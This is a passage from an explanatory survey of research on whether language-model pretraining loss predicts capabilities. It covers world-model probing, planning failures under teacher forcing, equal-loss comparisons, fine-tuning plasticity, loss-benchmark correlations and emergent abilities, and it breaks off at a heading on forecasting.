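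The same study also fine-tuned Othello models to draw the board. They often drew a wrong board that had exactly the same legal moves as the right one. This makes sense because the loss on the next move depends only on which moves are legal. It is also consistent with the accurate probes, because a probe that is right on 99.6% of squares gets all 64 right only 77% of the time if its errors are independent.

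A transformer that first learned to predict moves, and was then fine-tuned to identify which color had more discs, was right 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for one trained on the same task from random parameters. A model can therefore learn much that helps with related tasks without learning the complete rule.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, argue that details of the orbit model's design kept it from finding Newton's law. The model received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate tokens, so it had to learn which tokens stood for neighboring places, and it did so only roughly. The researchers gave new models the coordinates as ordinary numbers, with some noise added during training, and varied how many past positions each model could use.

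With only two past positions, predicting the next one comes down to finding the acceleration:

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + (time step)² × acceleration.

A linear probe could read the force from this model with an R² of 0.999, where 1 is a perfect fit. For the model given 100 past positions, the R² for the force was only about 0.9, but a probe could read the dimensions of the elliptical orbit with an R² of 0.998. That second model had fitted an ellipse to those positions and continued it.

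The model with the longer history also predicted better, because fitting an ellipse to many points is less sensitive to noise. Choosing the model with the lowest error would therefore have selected the poorer representation of force. The ellipses it fitted are a real regularity of orbits, but they are less useful for other problems. Liu and colleagues speculate that the force-based model would work better in unfamiliar situations.

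### A path whose first step is the hard one

The models in the experiments above all predicted their data well, but Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, designed a simple task on which training fails to produce a good predictor. In a path-star graph, several separate arms lead away from a central point. The model receives the connections in random order, along with the start and the goal, and has to write the path between them. Each graph has only one correct path, unlike the puzzles Chen and colleagues used to study coverage.

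For example, the arms might be 7→3→9→4 and 7→5→2→8, with 7 as the start and 8 as the goal. The correct path is 7, 5, 2, 8. The difficult step is choosing 5 instead of 3, which requires tracing the path back from 8. After that, the model only has to look up what follows 5 and then what follows 2.

In ordinary training, the model predicts each token after seeing the correct earlier ones, a method called teacher forcing. It can therefore predict 2 by looking up the connection that starts with 5, even if it would never have predicted 5 itself. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this shortcut the "Clever Hans cheat", after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its trainer's cues.

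The shortcut greatly lowers the loss. Suppose there are five arms of four points each, and 100 possible labels. A model that guesses evenly among the labels has a loss of 4.61 per point. After learning the shortcut, it predicts the last three points almost perfectly. If it guesses among the five arms for the first point, its loss there is ln 5, or 1.61, and its average loss over the four points is 0.40. The loss has fallen by 91%, but the model still finds the right path only 20% of the time.

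The average loss could still fall to zero, because the correct path is fully determined, but training doesn't get it that low. The models that failed to plan therefore didn't have the lowest possible loss. In the experiments, they eventually memorized the first step for all 200,000 training graphs but still guessed on new graphs.

Bachmann and Nagarajan's explanation is that the remaining signal is all or nothing, because tracing an arm back takes several steps and getting most of them right doesn't help predict the first point. If a network had ten candidate operations for each of four steps, only one of 10,000 combinations would work. The gradient would give little guidance towards that combination, as in the earlier example of a task that needed two skills at once.

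They tested this explanation by changing the training. In "teacherless" training, dummy tokens replaced the correct earlier points, so the model had to predict the whole path from the graph alone. In another version, the model learned to give the path from the goal back to the start, which made every step a simple lookup. The table shows how often GPT-2 Large found the whole path on new graphs.

| Arms | Points per arm | Ordinary training | Whole path at once | Reversed path |
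|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 48.9% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 5 | 4 | 19.4% | 99.0% | 99.6% |
| 10 | 4 | 10.3% | 97.8% | 99.8% |
| 20 | 4 | 3.5% | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| 2 | 19 | 49.2% | 0.0% | 99.9% |

When the model had to predict the whole path at once, it learned the later points first. The point just before the goal is easy to find in the list of connections, and knowing it helps the model find the one before that. Training on the first point alone gave only 18.9% accuracy on the graphs with five arms. The later points therefore seem to teach the model to trace the path back, and teacher forcing prevents this by making them too easy to predict.

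This repair failed on the largest graphs, and it worked for a small transformer trained from scratch only on the easiest one. Teacherless training also helped a small model learn three-digit addition from fewer examples, although writing the answer backwards helped more.

### Changing the objective or the data

Later work has found other ways to solve the task. *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025) trained a model to also predict the order in which later tokens appear. The model solved graphs with five arms perfectly. Models that used a more common form of multi-token prediction, with extra output layers to predict several tokens ahead, failed on the same graphs.

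Diffusion language models, which fill in missing tokens in varying orders instead of writing from left to right, can also work backwards from the goal. In *On the Trainability of Masked Diffusion Language Models via Blockwise Locality* (2026), ordinary left-to-right models stayed at about 20% accuracy on a five-armed graph, while standard diffusion models reached nearly 100%. But training was unstable, and runs that failed to find the backward order early could end up working forwards and guessing.

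*Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) compared several training methods on short synthetic stories. Three methods that trained models to predict additional tokens made them significantly worse at predicting the next one. A developer who compared only next-token loss would reject these methods, even if they made planning easier.

*Roll the dice & look before you leap* (Nagarajan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) extended the argument to small tasks with many good answers, which were simplified versions of creative work such as finding new connections in a network of facts or constructing new patterns. Next-token training made models memorize too much, while teacherless training and diffusion produced more varied and original answers.

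Changing the training data can be enough by itself to get a model to search further ahead. *The Depth Ceiling* (Xu, Jettkant and Ruis, 2026) describes an experiment by Saparov and colleagues in which small transformers learned to search at least 15 steps ahead. The training data mixed shallow problems with deep ones, so the models could learn a short search and then extend it.

Xu and colleagues then tested larger models without that help. They trained each model on graphs of a single depth and asked it to give only the first point, without writing out any reasoning. They counted a model as successful if it did clearly better than chance.

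| Model | Greatest depth at which it succeeded |
|---|---|
| Transformer with 1.6 million parameters, trained from scratch | 3 |
| Qwen 2.5-7B, fine-tuned | 3 |
| Qwen 3-32B, fine-tuned | 5 |
| GPT-4o, fine-tuned | 5 |
| GPT-5.4, given examples in the prompt | 7 |

The small transformer's success at a depth of three qualifies the original result, because Bachmann and Nagarajan's shortest arms had four points. Greater scale helped much more with the number of arms than with their length. Training directly on arms of six, seven or eight points had failed, but models fine-tuned on arms of five points could go on to handle up to eight, so they could carry out longer searches than they could discover through direct training.

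When models learned to write out the search, working backwards from the goal, they solved graphs 20 steps deep after only 20 training updates. The limit therefore applies to planning done entirely before the first token of the answer. Current models usually write out their reasoning on hard problems, which avoids this limit if they have learned suitable steps.

### From small models to large ones

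Othello-GPT disproves the claim that next-token training can teach only surface patterns. The taxi and orbit models show that a model can predict accurately without learning the underlying rule. One clear counterexample is enough to disprove a general claim, even if it comes from a tiny model. But these examples were chosen to make a point, so they can't show how often either outcome occurs in a model trained on trillions of words.

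Ordinary text differs from these data sets in ways that should often help. It contains maps as well as directions, explanations of gravity as well as descriptions of orbits, and easy and hard versions of many problems, like the mixed training data that made deep search learnable. But a subject may appear in only a few standard forms, like the shortest taxi routes, and a model may then handle those forms well and fail on unusual ones. Bachmann and Nagarajan suggest that training on novels might not teach a model to plan a plot twist, but they say it is unclear whether their result extends to ordinary text.

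Tests on larger models have also had mixed results. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) repeated the Othello test with seven language models, including Llama 2 and Mistral, and concluded that all of them had learned the board's layout, but these models were still learning from Othello games. *From Tokens to States* (2026) reports that Gurnee and Tegmark found that Llama 2 represents geographic locations and dates linearly, much as Othello-GPT represents its discs. This is better evidence about learning from ordinary text, though it concerns facts about places and times rather than a complete set of rules.

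The taxi study by Vafa and colleagues also included logic puzzles about where three people were sitting. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a single answer. But when two sets of clues left the same seating arrangements possible, it often accepted different further clues for each. It scored only 0.21 on the test of treating equivalent situations alike. The eight language models in the study scored between 0.08 and 0.53.

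In the orbit study, Vafa and colleagues gave o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro the positions of a planet and ten values of the force on it, and asked for the missing values. Most of the results were poor, although these models had been trained on a great deal of text about physics. The test covered only five solar systems. The prompt also didn't say that the numbers were forces, so the test measured whether the models would recognize where Newton's law applied rather than whether they could use it when asked.

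Most of these experiments examine one finished model per data set. They can show that a model with a low loss has not learned a rule, but not whether it would have learned the rule at a lower loss.

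## Language models compared at equal loss

If loss fully determined what a model can do, two models with the same loss would get the same scores on downstream tasks, even if they differed in other ways. Researchers can test this by training models that differ in something else, such as network size, to nearly the same loss and comparing their scores. When they can't match the losses, they can still check whether the model with the lower loss does better.

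### The same loss on artificial text

Nobody knows the lowest possible loss on ordinary text, so Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, generated their own text. They generated it from a random grammar, from a chain of hidden states, and from an existing language model limited to 2,000 tokens, which let them calculate the true probability of every missing token and so the lowest possible loss. They trained networks to fill in missing tokens until the loss had almost reached that minimum, then tested them on tasks such as identifying a hidden grammatical category, often with a linear probe on the frozen network.

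Scores kept rising after the loss stopped falling. Larger networks also scored higher than smaller ones with almost the same loss, by 6.9 percentage points on the grammar text, 4.5 on the hidden-state text and 2.0 on the text from the language model.

They also built two models meant to perform badly on downstream tasks. One was a network trained with a second objective that hurt this performance without changing the loss. The other was a "lookup table" whose internal representation of a text is just the list of true probabilities for the missing tokens.

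| Model, on the grammar text | Loss (minimum 3.196) | Task A | Task B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.204 | 89.9% | 49.2% |
| Training that spoils the tasks | 3.206 | 83.1% | 42.3% |
| Lookup table | 3.196 | 71.2% | 39.7% |

The lookup table scores worst even though it predicts perfectly. Saunshi and colleagues had attributed success on downstream tasks to the information in a model's next-word probabilities. But here a linear probe could extract useful information from an ordinary network's representation that it couldn't extract even from the true probabilities.

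### Flat and sharp minima

A large network can reach the same loss with many different parameter settings, and ordinary training ends at some of them far more often than others. This tendency is called the implicit bias of training. Liu and colleagues argue that training tends to reach flat minima, where small changes to the parameters hardly raise the loss.

A model with two parameters shows the difference between a flat minimum and a sharp one. Suppose it predicts the number a × b, the right answer is 1, and the loss is (ab − 1)². The loss is zero at a = b = 1 and also at a = 10, b = 0.1. Adding 0.1 to b raises the loss to 0.01 at the first minimum and to 1 at the second, so the first minimum is flatter. The usual measure of flatness is the trace of the Hessian, which is the sum of the loss's second derivatives with respect to each parameter. Here the trace is 2(a² + b²), which is 4 at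 the flat minimum and about 200 at the sharp one.

Training can drift towards flat minima because the gradient varies from batch to batch. Even a perfect predictor can't know which token a writer will choose, so each batch still pushes the parameters a little. Liu and colleagues proved that at a minimum, these random pushes are strongest in the directions where the loss curves most sharply. With a very small learning rate, over time they move the parameters along the set of minima to flatter points, where the Hessian of the loss has a smaller trace. The proof covers plain gradient descent on random batches and assumes that the minima form a smooth connected surface.

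The measurements were consistent with this. On a third grammar task, the ordinary network had a trace of 8.0 and an accuracy of 55.7%, while the network with the spoiling objective had a trace of 19.3 and an accuracy of 50.2%. Larger networks also reached flatter minima. This makes sense because a large network can contain a copy of a smaller one, so it has all the smaller one's solutions and many more.

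It is less obvious why a flat minimum should be more useful. Liu and colleagues could prove a link only for a toy language of matching brackets. One solution uses two units to count how many more opening than closing brackets there are. Another adds up many random features whose contributions largely cancel. Both fill in a missing bracket perfectly, but the second is sharper because small changes to the weights disrupt the canceling. The counting solution is the flattest, and it also works on strings that break the rules of the language.

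### Deep and wide networks

Before that study, Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2021) had found in *Scale Efficiently* that a network's shape matters too. They trained more than 200 transformers with between 5 million and 30 billion parameters to fill in missing stretches of web text, then fine-tuned them on 17 language tasks. The pretraining loss depended mainly on the number of parameters, but the scores after fine-tuning also depended strongly on how those parameters were arranged, and deeper, narrower networks tended to do better. In one comparison, a 12-layer model had better perplexity than a 32-layer model but scored 1.4 to 3.4 points lower on three groups of tasks.

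Chen and Wei (2026), in *Post-LayerNorm Is Back*, made a similar comparison between two newer models, each with three billion parameters and trained on the same 250 billion tokens. One had 512 layers with a width of 1,024, and the other had 128 layers with a width of 2,048. The wide model had a clearly lower training loss, but the average scores on 14 benchmarks were almost identical, at 52.3 for the deep model and 52.2 for the wide one. The deep model did better on school math problems (38.1 against 35.3) and on the MMLU exam questions (52.9 against 51.5). The wide model did better on eight of the 14, including common-sense tests such as HellaSwag. The extra depth seems to have helped with some kinds of problem and hurt with others, and the loss reflected neither effect. The models also used different learning rates, so depth may not explain the whole difference.

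The study mainly examined a new design called KEEL, which changes where a deep network rescales the signals passing between its layers. At one learning rate, KEEL had a slightly higher loss than the standard design but averaged about a point higher across 14 benchmarks, though it led on only nine of them. In a separate experiment on public web text, KEEL had both the lower loss and the higher average score. Even in this study, the design with the lower loss usually scored higher.

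### Training for longer

Training for longer is the simplest way to lower a model's loss. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) tested whether it also gives a better starting point for fine-tuning. They fine-tuned copies of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, saved at different points in its pretraining. Before fine-tuning, the model kept improving with more pretraining on every benchmark they checked. But after fine-tuning on Anthropic-HH, a set of conversations, the copy trained on 3 trillion tokens did up to 3% worse at following instructions and about 2% worse on science questions than the copy trained on 2.3 trillion. Its overall performance fell to that of a copy trained on 1.5 trillion tokens.

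The copies came from a single run in which the learning rate was still falling, which could have affected the comparison. Springer and colleagues therefore trained small models of 15 to 90 million parameters from scratch on 4 to 128 billion tokens, lowering the learning rate to zero in every run. They then added random noise to the finished parameters. The same amount of noise raised the loss more in models that had trained for longer. Longer training lowered the loss measured before the noise was added, but beyond a certain point it raised the loss measured afterward. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate had a similar effect.

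Springer and colleagues explain this with a simple two-layer network that learns the strongest patterns in its data first. Learning a pattern of strength σ lowers the loss by σ², but it also creates something for later noise to damage. With noise, the net change in the loss is at least

(2dγ² − σ) × σ,

where d is the network's width and γ is the size of the noise. In the idealized case, the change equals this amount. The following figures are for d = 100 and γ = 0.05.

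| Strength of the pattern | Loss removed by learning it | Extra loss from noise | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.00 | 1.00 | −3.00 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 | −0.50 |
| 0.4 | 0.16 | 0.20 | +0.04 |

Learning the strong patterns helps the model even if noise follows. The network learns the weak patterns last, and learning them lowers the loss before the noise but makes the model worse after it.

A lower learning rate during fine-tuning limits the damage, but the model also learns less. When the researchers chose the best learning rate for each of six fine-tuning tasks, very long pretraining still led to worse results on two of them. It also made the model worse at predicting ordinary web text after fine-tuning on four of the six. They didn't see the effect in OLMo-7B when it was pretrained on up to 3 trillion tokens. That is only about 430 tokens per parameter, compared with roughly 3,000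 for OLMo-1B, so larger models might need more pretraining before the effect appears.

This seems to contradict the finding that longer training leads to flatter minima, since damage from small random noise is a measure of sharpness. Springer and colleagues point out that training on web text rarely converges, so their models were still learning new patterns. The networks trained on artificial text had almost nothing left to learn and could only move between equally good solutions.

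Work on chemistry complicates this explanation. In *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?*, Sagawa and Kojima (2026) trained models with 60,000 to 204 million parameters to fill in missing symbols in molecules written as strings, such as CCO for ethanol. They then tested the models on 36 tasks, including predicting whether a molecule acts against HIV.

Larger models had a lower loss and usually did better on the tasks. But as a five-million-parameter model trained for longer, its scores after fine-tuning soon stopped improving, while its loss continued to fall. On 26 of the 36 tasks, its checkpoints with a lower loss tended to have worse scores with a linear probe. The minima became flatter throughout training, so flatness didn't predict the scores either.

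These results may not carry over to ordinary text. The string for a molecule gives its structure but not its effects in the body, whereas people often write about the properties of things. Learning about such properties is therefore more likely to help a model predict ordinary text than molecule strings.

### Settings and objectives that change what a model can learn later

The damage from overtraining resembles loss of plasticity, a decline in a network's ability to learn new things after long training. Researchers had studied this decline mostly in small networks and in reinforcement learning. Their explanations include a more sharply curved loss, parameters that grow in magnitude, and units that stop responding to any input.

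Weight decay shrinks each parameter slightly at every training step to keep parameters from growing. With a learning rate of 0.001 and the usual weight decay setting of 0.1, each parameter shrinks by 0.01% per step. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) trained models that differed only in this setting, then fine-tuned them on tasks that included six sets of worked reasoning problems. The table gives the best setting they found by each standard.

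| Model | Training tokens per parameter | Lowest pretraining loss | Best reasoning after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, 0.5 billion parameters | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2, 1 billion | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2, 1 billion | 20 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2, 4 billion | 20 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2, 1 billion | 140 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

The last row contains the clearest conflict. The loss was 2.609 with a weight decay of 0.1, 2.621 with 0.3, and 2.706 with 1.0, yet both models with higher losses did noticeably better after fine-tuning. The gap between the first and last losses is nearly 0.1, or about 10% higher perplexity, which is too large to call a near tie. In general, though, models with a lower loss tended to do better after fine-tuning, and in the largest model the same setting gave both the lowest loss and the best results after fine-tuning.

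Han and colleagues found three differences that might explain the benefit. With more weight decay, linear probes could identify the topic or sentiment of a text more accurately from the network. Some of the matrices that control attention, the mechanism by which a transformer relates tokens to one another, became simpler. The gap between training loss and held-out loss also shrank, which suggests that the models memorized less. The experiments don't show which of these differences, if any, makes fine-tuning work better. The researchers also caution that for very large models trained for a long time, a lower loss may help more than plasticity.

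The training objective can matter even more. In *Can Pre-training Indicators Reliably Predict Fine-tuning Outcomes of LLMs?*, Zeng, Hui and colleagues (2025) continued training a one-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens in 50 ways. They varied the mix of text, how they filtered and labeled it, and the objective, which was to predict the next token, fill in missing spans, or do both. They then fine-tuned all 50 models and tried to predict which model in each of the 1,225 pairs would do better.

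| Way of choosing the better model | Common-sense tasks | Questions with retrieved documents | Questions from memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower next-token perplexity | 33% | 38% | 35% |
| Lower perplexity on missing spans | 70% | 62% | 61% |
| Higher score on the document questions before fine-tuning, given a few examples | 70% | 77% | 70% |

Choosing by ordinary perplexity did worse than chance. A likely reason is that the models were trained on different objectives. Training a model to fill in gaps gives it less practice at predicting the next token, which worsens its ordinary perplexity, but earlier work had found that such training can help with fine-tuning. The result is strong evidence against using next-token loss to compare models trained on different objectives, but weaker evidence against using it to compare models that were all trained to predict the next token. The pairs also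 aren't independent. Each of the 50 models appears in 49 of them, so a few unusual models could affect many of the comparisons.

### When the loss is enough

Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, reached the opposite conclusion. They trained models with 14 to 600 million parameters on text from one large collection. Some models trained on each document once, some trained on the same documents up to dozens of times, and others also trained on paraphrases written by another language model.

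They plotted each model's loss on held-out text against its average accuracy on five benchmarks, and the points from all three methods fell on a single curve. Models this small can't reliably answer math, trivia and programming questions, so for those they measured bits per byte on the correct answers instead of accuracy. The points again fell on a single curve. Once they knew a model's loss, its training method didn't help them predict its score.

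In *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied pretraining with very little text. They trained a 150-million-parameter model repeatedly on the same 75 million tokens. With ordinary training, the held-out loss reached its minimum after 16 passes and then rose as the model memorized the text. To prevent this, they altered the training examples by replacing some tokens with random ones, reversing the text, or having the model predict a token further ahead.

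These changes lowered the loss from 4.000 to as little as 3.792. All seven altered versions tested had a higher average score on five benchmarks than the ordinary model, which scored 41.0%. But the model with the lowest loss came second, with 42.9%, behind a model with the fourth-lowest loss, 3.870, which scored 43.3%.

That reversal is almost certainly noise. One of the five benchmarks, COPA, has only 100 questions. The top model answered 60 correctly and the runner-up 58, and those two questions account for nearly all of the top model's lead. Noise also weakens the positive result, since without COPA, one of the seven altered versions falls below the ordinary model. Chen and colleagues treat the loss as their main measure and the benchmarks only as supporting evidence.

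### What could reconcile the results

The size of the difference in loss explains part of the disagreement. Suppose that a fall of 0.1 in the loss adds two points to a model's average score, and that factors the loss doesn't capture shift each model's score at random, with a standard deviation of one point. If two models' losses differ by 0.01, the model with the lower loss has a 56% chance of scoring higher. The chance rises to 92% if the losses differ by 0.1, and to over 99.9% if they differ by 0.3.

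The formula that Qin and colleagues fitted to their runs implies a gap in loss of about 1.3 between their smallest and largest models, even with unlimited text. Over such a wide range, the scores could follow one curve closely even if loss were a poor guide to choosing between models with similar losses. Tay and colleagues made the same point about their own results, accepting that a tiny model is unlikely to beat a very large one but noting that developers usually choose between models of similar size.

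It also matters whether the models differ only in how well they learned the same thing. Qin and colleagues drew all their text from one collection, used one type of network, and chose the learning rate and weight decay that gave the lowest loss. This removed most of the differences that caused problems in the other studies. Zeng and colleagues deliberately varied both the text and the training objective. Other researchers have used larger collections of models to examine how the choice of training text changes the scores that go with a given loss.

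Whether a model is fine-tuned before testing seems to matter most to how well the loss predicts its performance. The two studies in which the loss predicted performance well tested models without fine-tuning them. OLMo-1B also kept improving when tested this way, and got worse only after fine-tuning. This fits the proposed mechanisms, because the loss measures a model's predictions with its current parameters, and fine-tuning changes those parameters. Two models with the same predictions can respond very differently to the same change, like the two solutions to ab = 1. But fine-tuning can't be the whole explanation, since the linear probes in the chemical study left the network unchanged and their results still got worse.

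None of these explanations resolves the conflict in the weight-decay study, where the text, network and objective were the same and the difference in loss was large. The study is the strongest evidence here that choosing a base model by its loss can lead to a worse finished model, but it used a model with one billion parameters and limited later training to fine-tuning on examples. These studies did not test whether a base model's plasticity matters in the same way for reinforcement learning, which now accounts for much of what the leading models can do.

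## Statistical links between loss and benchmark scores, and forecasts made from them

Matched training runs are expensive, so most of those experiments used small models. Researchers can include much larger ones by checking how closely the benchmark scores of existing models follow their losses. If the link is close enough, developers should also be able to use it to forecast a model's capabilities before training it, which is a harder test of the link.

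### Scaling laws for the loss

Scaling laws are formulas that relate a model's loss to the resources that went into training it. The best known comes from Hoffmann and colleagues, who trained Chinchilla in 2022:

loss = E + A / N^α + B / D^β.

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The other letters are constants fitted to the results of many training runs. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and text, so it is an estimate of the text's entropy.

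Training takes about 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, which developers call the training compute. For any amount of compute, the formula gives the split between parameters and text that minimizes loss. With that split, the excess loss (the part above E) is proportional to compute raised to the power −αβ / (α + β). Hoffmann and colleagues estimated α at 0.34 and β at 0.28, so the exponent is about −0.15. Ten times as much compute then removes about 30% of the excess loss, and halving the excess takes about 90 times as much.

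OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes using such a law to forecast GPT-4's final loss on the company's internal code, shortly after training began. The company used a simpler formula, loss = aC^b + c, where C is compute, and fitted it to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. This forecast, which covered only the loss, was very accurate.

### A line through 31 models

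Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, compared the losses of 31 public base models with their scores on 12 benchmarks of knowledge, coding and math. They measured loss as the number of bits per character each model needed to encode web pages, code from GitHub and mathematics papers. They used the newest text available, to reduce the chance that the models had trained on it.

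Within each of the three areas, the correlation between bits per character and average score was about −0.95, where −1 would mean that every model lay exactly on a downward-sloping line. For the general-purpose models, averaged over all three areas, it was −0.93. These models came from different companies and used different tokenizers and training text, so the link isn't limited to one model family.

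The scores typically fell 3.1 percentage points above or below the line. That error is small compared with the gap between the weakest and strongest models, but large compared with the gaps between close competitors. If the models had covered only a fifth of the range in loss, with the same scatter around the line, the correlation would have been about −0.45.

The link also depends on measuring the loss on suitable text. It was much weaker when Huang and colleagues compared math scores with the loss on web pages, or knowledge scores with the loss on code. For the exam questions in MMLU, measuring the loss on textbooks instead of web pages strengthened the correlation from −0.89 to −0.93.

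Three of Alibaba's Qwen models did better at math than the line predicted. Huang and colleagues found signs that the models' training data included benchmark problems, so they left these models out of the math fit. DeepSeek's coding models also scored above the line, possibly for a similar reason, but the researchers kept them in because nobody could check this. The line therefore better describes models whose makers haven't prepared them for the tests. It also covers only base models that were already fairly capable.

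### One curve for models of different sizes

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on up to 3 trillion tokens and tested checkpoints on 12 English and Chinese benchmarks. They kept the training text, tokenizer and network design the same and varied only model size and length of training.

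A high correlation between loss and benchmark scores across checkpoints is easy to get, because loss falls and most abilities improve during training. Du and colleagues' better evidence is that their three model sizes shared one curve of score against loss on each benchmark. At a given loss, the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored about as well as a much larger one that had reached the same loss with less text. When they plotted scores against compute instead, the sizes followed different curves on most tasks. Another 28 models, trained from scratch with up to 6 billion parameters, mostly fell on the same loss curves too. They tested all of these models by prompting, so their result doesn't conflict with the differences other researchers found after fine-tuning.

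Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, also varied the training text. They plotted loss on general text against loss on the correct answers to benchmark questions for more than 6,000 checkpoints. Changing the training text shifted the curve a great deal. Changing the model's size, the learning rate or the amount of text the model could process at once hardly moved it, and even replacing a transformer with Mamba, a network with no attention mechanism, made little difference.

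The following figures are for models with about 420 million parameters after about 8 billion tokens of training. FineWeb-Edu consists of web pages selected for educational value, C4 is ordinary web text, and the Pile mixes many sources. Lower is better in every column.

| Training text | Network | Average loss on general text | Average loss on benchmark answers | Answers to exam questions (MMLU) | Endings of everyday scenes (HellaSwag) |
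|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | Llama | 3.58 | 4.04 | 2.24 | 3.02 |
| FineWeb-Edu | Mamba | 3.63 | 3.88 | 2.14 | 3.01 |
| C4 | Llama | 3.58 | 4.78 | 5.33 | 2.95 |
| C4 | Mamba | 3.61 | 4.75 | 5.04 | 2.94 |
| The Pile | Llama | 3.41 | 4.68 | 4.46 | 3.26 |
| The Pile | Mamba | 3.41 | 4.70 | 4.51 | 3.23 |

Two Llama models, one trained on FineWeb-Edu and the other on C4, have the same loss on general text but very different losses on exam answers. Models trained on the Pile predict general text best, but they predict the benchmark answers worse than the FineWeb-Edu models do. The order of FineWeb-Edu and C4 reverses on HellaSwag, so neither dataset is better for everything.

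Mayilvahanan and colleagues conclude that developers should choose the training text with care and can then pick the network and settings that lower the loss most efficiently. But they measured the loss on answers rather than accuracy, and didn't fine-tune the models. They tried only two settings of weight decay, neither above the usual 0.1, whereas the settings that helped models most after fine-tuning were often much higher.

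### What a correlation over models leaves open

A newer public model usually has more parameters and more, better-chosen training text than an older one, along with a lower loss and higher scores. The correlation between loss and scores across such models would look much the same whether scores rose because of better prediction in general, because larger networks store more facts, or because the newer text contained more exam questions.

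In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) suggest treating scale as many correlated variables. In the Gopher and Chinchilla model families they examined, perplexity on Wikipedia text tracked training compute so closely that it was hard to separate their effects using the data.

Du and colleagues separated the effect of loss from the effects of model size and length of training, and Mayilvahanan and colleagues separated it from the effect of the training text. These experiments support the conclusion that, for a fixed body of training text, loss predicts scores well whichever of the usual methods lowered it, which is a narrower claim than Huang's line suggests. An unusual method could change this relationship. If a model's only improvement were learning which quotation marks each website uses, its loss would fall but its scores would not rise. Mayilvahanan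 and colleagues cite a real case from Saunshi and colleagues, in which adding layers to a network gradually during training changed the relationship between its perplexity and its accuracy.

### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

Even when models share the same curve relating loss to benchmark score, the curve can be flat over a wide range of loss. In the experiments by Du and colleagues, scores on eight of the 12 benchmarks improved from the start. On the other four, which consisted of exam questions and math problems, all three large models stayed at chance level until their loss fell to about 2.2, and then began to improve. The 2.2 figure applies only to the text and tokenizer used in those experiments.

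Wei and colleagues had drawn attention to such jumps by collecting dozens of examples. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so extrapolating from the smaller models' results would not have predicted it. GPT-3 models, for instance, scored close to zero on three-digit arithmetic until they reached 13 billion parameters.

Flat benchmark scores can also mislead researchers about what a method can do. Even with 175 billion parameters, GPT-3 did no better than chance at judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suspected that the cause was the network design or the objective of predicting the next token. Google's PaLM, with a similar design and 540 billion parameters, later beat chance on the same test.

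If abilities really appear this way, a larger model might acquire a dangerous one without warning. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), argued that the jumps usually result from how answers are scored. If a model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets all k tokens of an answer right with probability p^k. Suppose the loss per token halves each time a model becomes ten times larger.

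| Relative size | Each token right (p) | 5-token answer right (p⁵) | 20-token answer right (p²⁰) | Wrong tokens out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 0.03% | under 0.01% | 16.0 |
| 10 | 45% | 1.8% | under 0.01% | 11.0 |
| 100 | 67% | 13.5% | 0.03% | 6.6 |
| 1,000 | 82% | 36.8% | 1.8% | 3.6 |
| 10,000 | 90% | 60.7% | 13.5% | 1.9 |
| 100,000 | 95% | 77.9% | 36.8% | 1.0 |

The number of wrong tokens falls steadily from the first model onward, but the scores for 20-token answers alone would make the ability seem to appear in the last two or three models. Small tests add to the impression of a jump, because the third model would score exactly zero about 70% of the time on a test of 1,000 questions with 20-token answers.

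Schaeffer and colleagues checked this with GPT-3 models on multiplication and addition. The jumps disappeared when they counted the edits needed to correct each answer. When they used more test questions, even the smallest model did better than chance under the original all-or-nothing scoring. They also found that over 92% of the claimed jumps in BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, involved two ways of scoring. One requires the whole answer to match exactly, and the other gives credit on a multiple-choice question only if the model assigns the right option the highest probability.

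Du and colleagues replied with evidence from multiple-choice exams, where each answer is a single choice, so p^k can't explain a jump. They replaced accuracy with the probability of the correct option, which changes smoothly, and this also stayed at chance level until the loss fell to about 2.2.

They also criticized a smooth measure that Schaeffer and colleagues had used, the Brier score. It adds up the squared differences between the probability a model gives each option and the correct value, which is 1 for the right option and 0 for the others. On four-option questions, a model that always gives option A a probability of 1 averages 1.5. One that always gives each option 0.25 gets a better score, 0.75, though neither model has learned anything about the questions. A drop in the Brier score that stays above 0.75 therefore doesn't show that a model is acquiring the ability.

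The p^k argument is convincing for long answers such as sums and programs. On the exams, Du and colleagues have the better evidence, although their models might have known some answers earlier without being able to match them to the options in the required format. A smooth measure also isn't enough to predict when an ability will become useful. Wei and colleagues had found that the loss on six BIG-Bench tasks was improving while accuracy was near chance, but they could not predict from this when accuracy would rise.

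### Forecasting scores before training

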